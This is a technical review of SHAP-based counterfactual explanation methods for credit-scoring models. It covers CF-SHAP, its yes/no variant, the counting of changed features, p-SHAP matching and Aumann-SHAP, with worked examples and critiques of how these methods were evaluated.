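A small change is of little use if it produces a combination of values that no real person has. The simulated user changes a few features and keeps the rest fixed, so they may end up with ten years of credit history at the age of 23. The model's decision about such a person is unreliable for the same reason that its scores for SHAP's mixtures are.

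Albini and colleagues therefore ran a second test on the same simulated changes, measuring plausibility as how close the point where the user stops is to real cases. A low-cost change can be implausible, because a model may give oddly low scores in a small region right next to the applicant where there is no data. An explanation that led there would do well on cost alone, since the applicant would need to change very little.

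CF-SHAP should have an advantage in this test because its directions point towards the user's nearest neighbours among real accepted people. But only the chosen features change, and they move towards an average of the neighbours and possibly past it, so the endpoint may not resemble any of them. The test also doesn't measure whether the user could make the change. Raising a 23-year-old's age to 40 and changing nothing else may produce a profile similar to those of many real borrowers. The claim of superiority in the paper's abstract refers to counterfactual-ability, and plausibility is better seen as a check that the changes that score well on it are not absurd.

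### Better attributions or better directions?

CF-SHAP had a second advantage in the comparison besides its reference points. The simulated user needs a direction for every feature, which ordinary SHAP doesn't provide. CF-SHAP used its derived trends, computed separately for each applicant. The other methods used one trend per feature for the whole dataset, according to a footnote in the paper.

CF-SHAP can do much better than a rival explanation on this test even when both rank the features identically. Suppose the model accepts people with few or many open accounts and refuses those in between. An applicant is at quantile 0.50 for open accounts, and the decision changes at 0.45 going down and at 0.80 going up. Both explanations rank open accounts first. Most of the applicant's accepted neighbours have fewer accounts, so CF-SHAP's user lowers the number, which takes a shift of 0.05. Over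 the whole dataset, more accounts go with better scores, so the rival's user raises the number, which takes a shift of 0.30.

If the score improves steadily with a feature, however, a global trend is right for everyone, while a local trend can be wrong, as it was for income with Eve and Femi. Discarding negative attributions prevents many of these errors, but not all. Local trends may therefore have helped CF-SHAP on some datasets and hurt it on others, and the published scores combine both effects with the effect of the background set.

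The comparison is reasonable for a lender deciding which explanation to send out, because the trends are part of CF-SHAP and the lender cares about the whole package. It is weaker evidence for the more interesting claim that nearby accepted cases give better *attributions* than a fixed background set. To test that claim, one would give both methods the same trends, first the global ones and then the local ones. If CF-SHAP kept its lead when both methods used global trends, the lead would be due to its attributions. If the rival caught up once it had the local trends, a lender could keep its existing SHAP values and add an arrow to each showing the local trend.

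At *K* = 1,000 on wine, the two methods use similar reference points and differ mainly in the directions. CF-SHAP's advantage collapses there, which suggests that its way of computing trends isn't enough by itself to produce the advantage. But a trend based on 1,000 wines is hardly local, so this result provides little evidence about trends based on 100.

### What a win is worth

The score measures how often CF-SHAP leads to a lower-cost change, but not by how much. Suppose it lowers the cost by 0.01 in 55 cases out of 100 and raises it by 0.10 in the other 45. The score would be +10, better than most of those in the table, but the average cost would be about 0.04 higher. Conversely, CF-SHAP's small loss on HELOC with one feature could hide a lower average cost. The median and average difference in cost would show whether CF-SHAP raises or lowers the cost overall, and by how much.

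The tests also don't measure how good any of these explanations is in absolute terms. One baseline could be a user who picks *k* features at random, which is the standard that *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* uses. Another could be the smallest possible change to *k* features, which a program can search for directly. Readers could then see whether CF-SHAP closes most of the gap between the two or whether all the SHAP versions do little better than random choice.

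The cost measure also favours CF-SHAP somewhat, because the search chooses neighbours by summing quantile differences and the L1 version of the test calculates the user's cost in the same way. A fairer test would measure cost on a scale that wasn't used to choose the neighbours.

The difficulty of changing a feature probably does not rise smoothly with the size of the change. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) describes a study in which people considered hypothetical credit refusals and chose among possible changes. Participants had firm limits for particular features and rejected options that exceeded them, even options they otherwise preferred. One would not consider any credit score above 780, because reaching it would take years of on-time payments. Another thought their income could not rise by more than 20% without a new job.

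For the applicant on £28,000, a 20% limit means a maximum of £33,600. Counterfactual-ability would score the move to £40,000 at 0.35, treating it as somewhat difficult, although the limit rules it out. The simulation also lets the user grow younger or erase a past default if the explanation indicates that change. Limits would be easy to add by counting any line that crosses one as a failure. This might change the rankings of the methods, particularly with *k* = 1, where the user could change nothing if the top-ranked feature were forbidden.

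### Evidence from people

The 2022 tests had no human participants. In their 2023 follow-up, Albini and colleagues reused counterfactual-ability and plausibility, with the same effort rules and cost measures, so the follow-up is not an independent check on the evaluation method.

The closest thing to an outside test is *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, from researchers at the fraud-detection company Feedzai and the University of Porto. In the study, 37 people, including five professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews of cases from five datasets, one of which was HELOC. They saw the model's score with either one of eight versions of SHAP or no explanation, and judged whether the case was a risk. They also said how confident they were and whether the explanation was clear.

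Two of the eight versions are related to CF-SHAP. One cites the 2022 paper and uses counterfactual points as the background set, but it generates artificial points with a program called DiCE instead of looking up real neighbours. The other uses training cases whose scores fall in a chosen range, which is similar to comparing with everyone the model accepts.

Neither made participants more accurate, nor did any of the other six. With the counterfactual version, the odds of a correct decision were 1.02 times those with no explanation. The standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.5, so a moderate benefit or harm remains possible. But the odds of reporting a higher level of confidence were 1.55 times as high as with no explanation, one of the largest increases in the study. People who become more confident without becoming more accurate are more likely to accept the model's mistakes,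 so *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* warns designers about counterfactual versions.

The participants found the version with filtered scores confusing. Its odds of a "clear" rating were 0.68 times the average, compared with 1.25 times for the counterfactual version. Yet the filtered version did best on several of the standard automatic measures, including how few features carried most of the attribution. None of those measures was associated with higher clarity or confidence. Counterfactual-ability was not among them, but the result is a reason not to assume that an explanation is useful because it scores well in a simulation.

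This is weaker evidence against CF-SHAP than it looks, because participants saw only approximations of the explanations. To produce explanations within milliseconds, the researchers trained neural networks to approximate each version of SHAP. Most of the approximations were good, but the one for the counterfactual version ranked the correct feature first only 53% of the time, against 80% for ordinary SHAP with a random background and 90% for the filtered version. Participants who were supposed to see the counterfactual explanation therefore saw the wrong feature at the top in nearly half of cases. The study also used artificial points generated by DiCE, and real neighbours might have given steadier explanations.

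The task also differed, because a fraud analyst wants to know whether the model is right about a case, while a refused borrower wants to know what to change. An explanation that is useless to the analyst could still help the borrower. The display showed the four largest attributions with short reasons such as "Age value of 70 is high", and nobody had to plan or carry out a change.

Studies of people affected by a decision are more favourable to counterfactuals in general. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) summarises several of these studies and reports that people tend to find counterfactual explanations easier to act on than lists of important features, especially after bad news. But a counterfactual that doesn't fit a person's needs may be worse than such a list. It is hard to say whether CF-SHAP counts as a counterfactual explanation or a feature list, because it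 calculates its numbers from counterfactuals but shows the applicant a list of features with arrows.

A study of CF-SHAP could borrow from *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), which compared standard automatic measures with human judgement. Its 167 participants each rated 12 counterfactuals, from a pool of 85, on qualities such as how satisfying they were. They saw the original case and the counterfactual in a table with the changed features highlighted. In a study of CF-SHAP, one group could see its ranked list and arrows, another the list from ordinary SHAP with the same arrows, and a third a plain table of accepted neighbours. As well as rating the explanations, participants would have to choose changes they could make in their own lives, and the researchers would then run the model on the result.

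Such a study should also let people state their limits before they see any explanation. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* describes an experiment in which participants benefited more from ruling out changes, or setting a range for them, than from saying which features they would rather change first. CF-SHAP as published takes neither limits nor preferences as input. A lender could add limits by removing neighbours that fall outside them before computing the explanation, but would then have to look further from the applicant for replacements.

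## Using the yes/no decision, and the link to counting changed features

CF-SHAP uses the model's decision to choose an applicant's neighbours, but then divides the model's score among the features. In their 2023 follow-up, Albini and colleagues divided up the decision instead, mainly to compare SHAP with a simpler way of ranking features, which is to count how often counterfactuals change each one. They prove that the two methods give identical results if the counterfactuals contain no unnecessary changes.

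### Dividing up the decision

The yes/no variant, which the paper calls BIN-CF-SHAP, replaces the score *f* with the decision *F*:

$$v(S) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{x' \in B} F\big(x_S,\, x'_{N \setminus S}\big)$$

The model refuses the applicant (*F* = 1) and accepts every counterfactual point (*F* = 0), so by local accuracy the attributions always add up to 1.

The invented applicant, who earns £28,000 and has missed three payments, shows the effect. The reference point is Hugo, who earns £40,000 and has missed none.

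| Taken from the applicant | Score | Decision, threshold 0.5 | Decision, threshold 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Income | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| Missed payments | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the missed payments turn an acceptance into a refusal whether they join first or second, so their attribution is 1 and income's is 0. Dividing up the score gave the missed payments 0.45 and income 0.15. If the bank lowers the threshold to 0.35, either feature causes a refusal when it joins first, so each gets ½. The score attributions against Hugo stay the same because they don't depend on the threshold.

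A fixed total of 1 makes applicants easier to compare than under CF-SHAP, where the total depends on the neighbours' scores. But it doesn't show by how much someone missed the threshold. At the 0.5 threshold, the applicant's income gets an attribution of zero, although it raises the score by up to 0.2.

With a yes/no outcome, a feature's attribution against one reference point is the share of orders in which changing that feature flips the decision, like the deciding vote on a motion. This holds at least if no feature ever turns a refusal back into an acceptance. Datta, Sen and Zick applied the Shapley value to one person's yes/no classification in 2016, in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, although Albini and colleagues later described querying the decision as new in feature attribution. The 2016 paper also suggested explaining why person A got a different result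 from person B by replacing A's values with B's. The 2023 paper adds the use of counterfactual points as the people to compare with.

Using the yes/no decision instead of the score rules out the fast algorithm for tree models, because the score is a sum over trees and the decision is not. Albini and colleagues had to use Kernel SHAP with 10,000 sampled feature groups, which gives only approximate values.

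### Counting how often a feature changes

Suppose a program produces several counterfactuals for one applicant. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, score each feature by the fraction of counterfactuals that change it:

$$\psi_i = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{x' \in B} \mathbf{1}[x_i \neq x'_i]$$

The symbol **1**[…] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. The idea is that a feature which must often change to get a different decision is probably important.

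The total of these scores depends on how many features the counterfactuals change. If every counterfactual changes five features, the total is 5. Albini and colleagues therefore normalise the scores, so that a counterfactual with *c* changes gives each changed feature 1/*c* instead of 1. The scores then add up to 1, like those of the yes/no variant. Normalising also gives more influence to counterfactuals that change few features. If one counterfactual changes only missed payments and another changes five other features, plain counting gives each of the six features ½, while normalised counting gives missed payments ½ and the others 1/10 each.

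Counting works badly with the real neighbours that CF-SHAP uses. Two people rarely have exactly the same income, so income counts as changed for almost every neighbour, whether or not the model uses it. Eve and Femi, the applicant's two nearest accepted neighbours in the earlier example, both differ from the applicant in income and missed payments. Counting therefore gives the two features the same score, even though Femi earns less than the applicant.

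This is less of a problem for programs that try to change few features. In *FLEX*, Keshtmand, Nzoyem and Clark (2025) extend counting from single cases to groups of similar cases and whole datasets, and let the user set how large a change must be to count. They used DiCE to generate counterfactuals for a model of traffic-accident severity, and about seven in ten of these changed at most two features. Over the whole dataset, FLEX's top three features were the same as SHAP's, but in a different order.

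But the counts then depend on the program that generates the counterfactuals. Mothilal and colleagues compared the counts with SHAP and with LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the case. One of their datasets, German-Credit, describes loan applicants by 20 features. When they counted the changes that DiCE made, the number of existing credits and the number of dependants ranked highest for 98% of the test cases, while LIME ranked these features only 13th and 18th. When they generated the counterfactuals with the method of Wachter and colleagues, a different feature ranked highest, which LIME ranked 16th.

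Mothilal and colleagues regard such differences as useful, because counting can reveal ways to change the decision using features that SHAP and LIME rank low. That is fair, but DiCE is designed to find counterfactuals that differ from one another. A high count may therefore mean only that DiCE changed the feature to make its counterfactuals more varied.

### An example with an irrelevant change

Albini and colleagues use a small logical model to show what counting misses. A feature is 1 if it has the applicant's value and 0 if it has the counterfactual's:

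$$F = x_1 \wedge \big(x_2 \vee (x_3 \wedge x_4)\big)$$

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". For example, the bank might refuse anyone with a short credit history (*x*₁) who also has either a recent default (*x*₂) or both high debt (*x*₃) and a low income (*x*₄). The applicant has all four problems and has also moved house recently (*x*₅), which the model ignores. The counterfactual changes all five features and leaves a sixth unchanged.

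The calculation of the yes/no attributions starts with the counterfactual and puts the applicant's values back one at a time, in a random order. The feature that turns the acceptance into a refusal gets the credit for that order. Only the first four features matter, and they have 24 possible orders.

- **Short history** causes the switch if it comes after the default, or after both debt and income. The first has a probability of 1/2 and the second of 1/3. Both happen if history comes last, with a probability of 1/4. The attribution is 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 = 7/12.
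- **The default** causes it if history is already back, but debt and income are not both back. History comes before the default in 1/2 of the orders, and in 1/4 of all orders debt and income do too. That leaves 1/4, or 3/12.
- **High debt** causes it only if history and income come before it and the default after it. This happens in two of the 24 orders, which gives 1/12. Low income gets 1/12 by the same argument.
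- **The house move** never causes it and gets 0.

Normalised counting gives all five features 1/5, including the house move, so the feature that matters most gets the same score as one that the model doesn't use.

The attributions are correct, but the paper misinterprets them. It calls *x*₁ necessary for the counterfactual, meaning that restoring the applicant's value would bring back the refusal. But someone with a short history and none of the other problems gets the loan. The short history is necessary for the *refusal*, so lengthening it is enough to get accepted.

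The same confusion affects the paper's list of the smallest changes that reverse the decision. The paper lists {1, 2} and {1, 3, 4}, but by its own definition the correct sets are {1}, {2, 3} and {2, 4}. The applicant can reverse the refusal by lengthening the credit history, or by clearing the default and either reducing debt or raising income. Clearing the default alone is not enough, because high debt and a low income together still lead to refusal.

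The printed sets are instead the smallest ones that guarantee the refusal. Anyone with a short history and a recent default is refused, whatever their other values are. *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (Létoffé, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "abductive explanation" for a smallest set of features that guarantees the decision, and "contrastive explanation" for a smallest set that can be changed to reverse it. Each kind determines the other. To reverse a decision, the applicant has to change at least one feature in every abductive explanation. Here {1} is a contrastive explanation because *x*₁ is in both printed sets, and {2, 3} is another because it contains one feature from each.

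An applicant who took the printed sets as advice would do unnecessary work, for example by clearing the default as well as lengthening the history. The attributions would not reveal the mistake. If every "and" in the model becomes an "or" and every "or" an "and", the result is

$$F = x_1 \vee \big(x_2 \wedge (x_3 \vee x_4)\big)$$

For this model, the printed sets are correct and *x*₁ is necessary for the counterfactual, but the attributions are again 7/12, 3/12, 1/12, 1/12 and 0. The applicant therefore can't tell from the attributions whether lengthening the credit history is enough to get the loan, as in the original model, or required but not enough, as in this one.

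### When the two methods agree

Albini and colleagues call a counterfactual *maximally sparse* if it needs every one of its changes. Let *C* be the set of changed features. For a refused applicant, the condition is

$$F\big(x_S,\, x'_{N \setminus S}\big) = 1 \quad \text{for every non-empty } S \subseteq C$$

A comparison passes this test if undoing any of the changes, alone or together, brings back the refusal. The comparison with Hugo fails at a threshold of 0.5, because the applicant can keep the lower income and still be accepted. It passes at 0.35, because the applicant needs both changes to be accepted.

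The theorem says that if all the counterfactuals are maximally sparse, the yes/no variant and normalised counting give exactly the same numbers. The proof takes one counterfactual at a time:

1. An unchanged feature has the same value in the applicant and the counterfactual. Swapping it never affects the decision, so both methods give it 0.
2. Suppose the counterfactual has *c* changed features. As soon as one of them returns to the applicant's value, the model refuses, and putting back the others makes no further difference. The changed features are therefore interchangeable, and the Shapley value gives interchangeable players equal shares.
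3. By local accuracy, the shares add up to 1, so each changed feature gets 1/*c*. This is what normalised counting gives it.

Both methods then average over the counterfactuals, so the final scores agree too.

The paper's version of step 2 describes a game in which all *c* members are needed to win, but under the paper's definition of *v*, a single member is enough to restore the refusal. All *c* are needed only if the game starts with the applicant and the aim is acceptance. The features are interchangeable in both cases, so the theorem still holds.

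Albini and colleagues also extend the result to other ways of measuring voting power. They include the Banzhaf value as an example, but this needs a correction, because the equivalence holds for that value only after rescaling the values for each counterfactual so that they add up to 1. The Banzhaf value averages a player's marginal contributions with equal weight for every group the player could join, whereas the Shapley value weights the groups by how many orders produce them, as Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dimensions of Power*. Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, study the same game and show that each of the *c* features has a Banzhaf value of 1/2^(*c*−1). With three changed features, each has a Banzhaf value of 1/4 rather than its Shapley value of 1/3, so the Banzhaf values add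 up to only 3/4.

The theorem gives counting a sounder basis if someone first removes the unnecessary changes. The counts are then Shapley values, and a feature that the model ignores gets nothing. But they are Shapley values for the shortened counterfactuals, which can differ from those for the original ones. In the logical example, the three correct shortened sets give

$$\tfrac13, \quad \tfrac13, \quad \tfrac16, \quad \tfrac16, \quad 0$$

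Credit history and the default now tie, whereas history previously had more than twice the default's attribution. Huang and colleagues define a score that does this calculation over all the smallest decision-reversing sets, optionally weighting them. Finding every such set can be slow. On one dataset with a boosted-tree model, the type used in the CF-SHAP tests, computing their score took several hundred thousand times as long as computing SHAP.

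Even with maximally sparse counterfactuals, the ranking depends on which ones the program finds. Mothilal and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs 1 if 0.45*x*₁ + 0.1*x*₂ is at least 0.5, applied to a case where both features equal 1. Lowering *x*₁ alone to 0.88 reverses the decision, and so does lowering *x*₂ alone to 0.49, so both counterfactuals are maximally sparse. If the program returns one of each, both features score ½. If it returns three that lower *x*₁ and one that lowers *x*₂, the scores are ¾ and ¼, although neither the model nor the applicant has changed.

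The yes/no variant gives equal credit to every changed feature in a single maximally sparse counterfactual, so only the score can distinguish between them. Meulemeester, De Oliveira and Martens (2023), in *Calculating and Visualizing Counterfactual Feature Importance Values*, consider a credit-card application that succeeds if the applicant is 28 instead of 20 and earns $4,000 instead of $1,200. Neither change is enough alone, so the yes/no variant would give each ½. Their method, CounterShapley, divides the rise in the score from 0.2 to 0.95 and gives salary 53.3% and age 46.7%. Meulemeester and colleagues say that SHAP can't compare two cases in this way, but SHAP with the counterfactual as its only reference point gives the same values with the opposite sign.

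### What the 2023 experiments found

Albini and colleagues trained XGBoost models on HELOC, Lending Club and Adult, which contains 1994 US census records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. As in the 2022 tests, the counterfactuals were the 100 nearest cases with the opposite decision. For the sparse versions, they used a search to undo unnecessary changes in each neighbour and kept the result with the smallest quantile distance from the applicant.

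The search undoes one change at a time and abandons a branch as soon as the model rejects the applicant. In a non-monotonic model, this can miss a sparser point, because undoing a second change might make the model accept the applicant again. Some of the resulting points may therefore not be maximally sparse in the strict sense, and the theorem doesn't guarantee agreement for them.

The first experiment used Kendall's rank correlation to measure how much each modification changed the ranking of the features across 1,000 cases. The correlation is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

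| Modification | Average correlation between rankings |
|---|---|
| Normalising the counts | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| Using the decision instead of the score, original neighbours | 0.89 |
| Using the decision instead of the score, sparse counterfactuals | 0.94 to 0.97 |
| Making counterfactuals sparse, SHAP-based methods | 0.43 to 0.84 |
| Making counterfactuals sparse, counting methods | 0.03 to 0.77 |

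Normalising hardly matters here, probably because nearly all real neighbours differ from the applicant in many features, so it divides the counts by similar numbers. Replacing the score with the decision also has a modest effect, and some of the difference may be error from the Kernel SHAP approximation.

Removing unnecessary changes matters much more. The ranking from counting had almost no relation to the ranking after the clean-up (a correlation of 0.03). SHAP-based rankings changed less because SHAP already gives little or no credit to changes that do nothing. They still changed considerably because a shortened counterfactual is a different reference point. Several other measures of agreement gave similar results, and the methods agreed more about the top three features than about the top ten.

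The second experiment used four measures of quality. Two were counterfactual-ability, the simulated cost of reversing the decision, and plausibility, which depended on the distance from the changed applicant to the five nearest real cases. Both recorded how often a method did better than ordinary SHAP. The other two came from Mothilal and colleagues:

- **Necessity** is the percentage of attempts that reverse the decision when only the top *k* features may change.
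- **Sufficiency** is the percentage of attempts that *fail* to reverse it when every feature except the top *k* may change.

Both names refer to the original decision. If changing a feature reverses a refusal, its current value was necessary for that refusal. High necessity is therefore good for an applicant who plans to change the top-ranked features.

Earlier results suggest that changing a single feature will often fail to reverse the decision. On German-Credit, Mothilal and colleagues found that changing only one of the three features that SHAP or LIME ranked highest reversed the decision in less than half of attempts, and often in less than 30%. Changing the other seventeen features together almost always worked, but comparing seventeen features with one is lopsided. On Adult, Datta and colleagues found that for more than half of 19,537 people, replacing any single feature with random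 values from the data never changed the classification.

In the 2023 tests, the SHAP-based variants performed similarly on all four measures, with the main exception being plausibility on Lending Club, where they differed more. Albini and colleagues note that removing changes can make counterfactuals less realistic, because the resulting points mix some of the neighbour's values with the applicant's. The counting methods differed substantially from one another. The researchers warn against using counts to find out which features matter to the model unless the counterfactuals are sparse.

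These results give a lender little reason to replace the score with the yes/no decision in CF-SHAP. The rankings are similar, the measured quality is about the same, and the score version can use the fast exact algorithm for trees. The case against plain counting is stronger because it rests on both the simulated users and the logical example, which shows that counting can give an irrelevant feature as much credit as the one that matters most.

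## Later methods that change how applicants and counterfactuals are compared

The yes/no variant keeps CF-SHAP's comparisons and changes only the quantity divided among the features. Other methods change which counterfactuals are matched with each applicant, how the features move between the applicant's values and the counterfactual's, or who decides what makes a good reference point. Only the p-SHAP researchers, who changed the matching, tested their method against forms of CF-SHAP.

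### Matching a group with a group

CF-SHAP searches for each applicant's neighbours separately, so it is always clear which points to compare the applicant with. Some other programs take a group of refused applicants and return a group of counterfactuals without indicating which counterfactuals belong to which applicant. In *Joint Distribution-Informed Shapley Values for Sparse Counterfactual Explanations*, You, Bian and Cao (2024) introduce p-SHAP, which matches the two groups before computing attributions. Their paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

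The match is a table of weights. Write *p*ₐⱼ for the weight that links applicant *a* with counterfactual *j*. Every applicant has a fixed total weight to hand out, and every counterfactual has a fixed total to receive. Optimal transport, a technique for moving goods from one set of places to another at the lowest total cost, chooses the weights that minimise

$$\sum_{a} \sum_{j} p_{aj}\, \lVert x^{(a)} - x'^{(j)} \rVert^2$$

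The double bars stand for straight-line distance. You and colleagues can also add a term that spreads the weights more evenly and speeds up the calculation. For applicant *a*, the score with only the features in *S* present is then a weighted average:

$$v(S) = \frac{\sum_j p_{aj}\, f\big(x^{(a)}_S,\, x'^{(j)}_{N \setminus S}\big)}{\sum_j p_{aj}}$$

You et al. subtract a constant from this, which doesn't affect the attributions. They describe CF-SHAP as a special case of their method, p-SHAP. p-SHAP is also nearly a special case of CF-SHAP, since Albini et al.'s definition allows unequal weights. The difference is that in p-SHAP, one applicant's weights depend on the other applicants.

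Suppose two refused applicants differ only in the length of their credit history, which is four years for one and five for the other, and a program returns counterfactuals with six and nine years. Matching four with six and five with nine gives squared distances of 4 and 16, a total of 20. The other match gives 25 + 1 = 26, so optimal transport chooses the first. The applicant with five years is only one year short of the nearer counterfactual, but p-SHAP uses the one four years away because the other applicant is matched with the nearer one. If each year lowers the score by 0.5, this applicant's history gets an attribution of 2.0 instead of 0.5.

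An applicant's explanation would change with the other people in the batch, which is awkward for a bank that has to explain each refusal on its own. The method makes more sense for a developer who wants to know what would get a whole group accepted.

With CF-SHAP's own search, both applicants would get the six-year case as their nearest neighbour. The group of counterfactuals would then contain that case twice. Optimal transport would not change the pairs, because no rearrangement can bring an applicant closer than their own nearest case if the search and the matching use the same distance measure. With one neighbour per applicant, p-SHAP therefore adds little for a lender that already uses a neighbour search.

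### When a generator's own pairs mislead

Some programs record which counterfactual they produced for each applicant. You et al. argue that using these pairs can be a mistake, because they reflect how the program happened to search.

Lena has a debt ratio of 40 and five years of history, and Milo has a debt ratio of 30 and three years. Both get 0.5 on the earlier linear score, and the bank refuses both. A program that tries random changes returns a debt ratio of 29 and four years of history for Lena, and a debt ratio of 39 and six years for Milo. The model accepts both points.

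| Lena's reference point | Debt attribution | History attribution |
|---|---|---|
| (29, 4), from the program | +1.1 | −0.5 |
| (39, 6), after swapping | +0.1 | +0.5 |

With the reference point the program paired with Lena, her debt seems to be the whole problem and her history seems to help her. If she and Milo swap reference points, her history becomes the most important factor. One more year of history would get her the loan. Optimal transport makes this swap, which also gives Milo a much closer reference point, because it shortens the total distance between applicants and their reference points.

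There is little evidence that this happens in practice. You and colleagues compared optimal transport with recorded pairs on only one dataset, German Credit, using the generator DiCE and a nearest-neighbour search for which they cite the CF-SHAP paper. Optimal transport did better in some cases but not all. They also calculated the best result achievable with the recorded pairs. With DiCE, those pairs already came close to that result, but with the neighbour search both matching methods fell short of it.

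In this test, You and colleagues measured the gap between the changed applicants' average score and the counterfactuals' average score, so an applicant far past the threshold can offset one the model still refuses. Elsewhere in the paper, they recommend using the true pairs when they are known, so their results are better read as a reason to check the pairs than as a reason to discard them.

### Using the attributions to cut the number of changes

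You and colleagues wanted p-SHAP mainly as a tool for shortening counterfactuals. Their procedure, COLA, works as follows:

1. Generate counterfactuals for a group with any program.
2. Match them with the applicants.
3. Compute the p-SHAP value of every feature for every applicant.
4. Drop the signs and rescale the values so that they add up to 1 over the whole group.
5. Use these numbers as probabilities to draw *C* entries at random, where an entry is one feature of one applicant.
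6. Replace each drawn value with the value from the applicant's best-matched counterfactual, or with a weighted average over several, and leave everything else alone.

The budget *C* covers the whole group, so some applicants may get several changes and others none. Dropping the attributions' signs is risky. Against the point (29, 4), Lena's history has an attribution of −0.5, which means it is already better than the counterfactual's. COLA would still draw her history with nearly half the probability of her debt, and if it did, it would shorten her history. The simulated user in the CF-SHAP tests avoids this by discarding negative attributions.

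The tests covered four datasets, five programs for generating counterfactuals and 12 types of model. You et al. measured the share of the gap between the applicants' and counterfactuals' scores that the changes closed. Each figure is an average over four randomly chosen combinations of program and model, each run 100 times.

| Dataset | Changes per person to close 80% | Changes per person to close 100% | Share of the original changes, at 100% |
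|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1.70 | 3.13 | 45% |
| Hotel bookings | 2.50 | 4.44 | 26% |
| COMPAS (criminal defendants) | 1.25 | 2.45 | 30% |
| HELOC | 2.35 | 7.75 | 45% |

No rival version closed the whole gap on any dataset. But unlike the published method, the rivals labelled CF-SHAP in this comparison matched each applicant either with all the counterfactuals equally or with one at random. Random matching still needed only 2.73 changes to close 80% of the gap on HELOC. The results are good evidence that a sensible match matters, but they don't show that optimal transport beats nearest-neighbour matching, which You and colleagues tested only on German Credit.

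Their theory doesn't settle the matter either. They prove that optimal transport minimises an upper bound on the gap between the applicants' current scores and the target scores. But that gap is measured before anyone changes anything, so it is the same however the two groups are matched. The proof also assumes that a small change in the features can change the score only slightly, which is not true of tree models. Another theorem describes *v(S)* as a causal effect, but You and colleagues warn readers in their ethics statement not to interpret the attributions causally.

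*xai-cola* (Zhu and You, 2026) describes a Python library for applying the procedure. The library trims counterfactuals from any generator and accepts models built with scikit-learn or PyTorch.

### Small steps instead of one jump

When SHAP compares an applicant with a counterfactual, it switches each feature directly from one value to the other, so the model's outputs at intermediate values don't affect the result. *Aumann-SHAP* (Belahcen and Mussard, 2026) divides each feature's move into *m* equal steps and treats every step as a separate player. A feature's share is the sum of its steps' Shapley values.

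They do this only for interactions, the part of the change in score that features produce together. Whatever a feature achieves alone stays with that feature. Let *s* and *t* be the fractions of two features' moves completed so far, and *g(s, t)* the model's output at that point. The interaction is what remains after subtracting the separate effects:

$$r(s, t) = g(s, t) - g(s, 0) - g(0, t) + g(0, 0)$$

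Suppose an applicant needs both less debt and a longer history, and neither helps without the other. Completing a fraction *s* of the debt reduction and a fraction *t* of the extra history improves the score by *s* × *t*², so making both changes in full improves it by 1.

When each feature moves in one jump, the feature that moves second gets all the credit, so each receives ½ on average over the two orders. With *m* = 2, each feature moves in two half-steps, which can come in six orders. A half-step in debt (D) improves the score by ½ × *t*², where *t* is the fraction of its move that history (H) has completed by then.

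| Order of steps | Credit to debt |
|---|---|
| D D H H | 0 |
| D H D H | 0.125 |
| D H H D | 0.5 |
| H D D H | 0.25 |
| H D H D | 0.625 |
| H H D D | 1 |

The average is 5/12 for debt, which leaves 7/12 for history. As the steps get smaller, a random order moves both features at nearly the same pace, and the path approaches the straight line between the applicant and the counterfactual. On that line *s* and *t* are equal, and debt's share becomes

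$$\int_0^1 \tau^2 \, d\tau = \frac{1}{3}$$

Belahcen and Mussard use the same formula as a test. They call ⅓ and ⅔ the ground truth, though these values are only the limit of their own method, and they call the equal split a permanent bias. Those values suit someone who improves both features gradually and in parallel, while the equal split suits someone who might finish either one first.

If the improvement were *s* × *t* instead, both features would get ½ for any number of steps. Yes/no features have no halfway values, so Belahcen and Mussard blend the model's outputs at the two end values. When two interacting features are both blended this way, their interaction is always a multiple of *s* × *t*, so each feature gets half of it.

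Their main lending example doesn't fit this. A German Credit applicant's counterfactual includes opening a checking account and clearing a poor credit history, which they describe as yes/no features. The interaction between these two changes raises the predicted chance of being creditworthy by 0.132. An equal split would give each feature 0.066, but Aumann-SHAP gives the checking account 0.114 and credit history 0.018. The unequal split suggests that they ran the model on impossible inputs, such as half a checking account.

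Aumann-SHAP and the equal split ranked the features differently for 17 of 138 applicants (12%), though this doesn't show which ranking is better. In a heart-disease example, cholesterol's share of a three-way interaction changes from +0.0034 to −0.0044, and Belahcen and Mussard warn that the wrong sign could misdirect treatment. But the entire interaction accounts for only 0.0103 of the model's output, so few doctors would act on it with either sign.

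In a more useful test, Belahcen and Mussard turned an image of a handwritten 1 into a 7 by changing pixels in order of importance. The model's probability for a 7 passed 50% after four pixels with Aumann-SHAP and after five with the equal split. Both needed six pixels to reach 90%. When they instead ordered the pixels by how much their brightness differed between the two images, they needed 14 to reach 50%. In this one example, nearly all of the gain came from using Shapley values rather than from the small steps.

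Belahcen and Mussard do not cite CF-SHAP, but their tests indirectly compare it with Aumann-SHAP. The equal split they test gives the same numbers as CF-SHAP with a single counterfactual point, with the signs reversed. Aumann-SHAP would be hard to extend to 100 real neighbours. With *m* steps per feature, the exact calculation for *k* interacting features needs (*m* + 1)^*k* model outputs, and Belahcen and Mussard consider it practical for up to six features. A HELOC neighbour can differ from the applicant on all 23 features, which would require more than 10²³ outputs at ten steps each. Random sampling could give approximate answers, but the method is much better suited to counterfactuals that change few features.

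### Integrated gradients from a counterfactual

With ever smaller steps, a feature's separate effect and its shares of the interactions add up to its integrated gradient, an attribution that researchers often use for neural networks. For a case *x* and a reference point *x′*, which this literature calls a baseline, it is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x; x') = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

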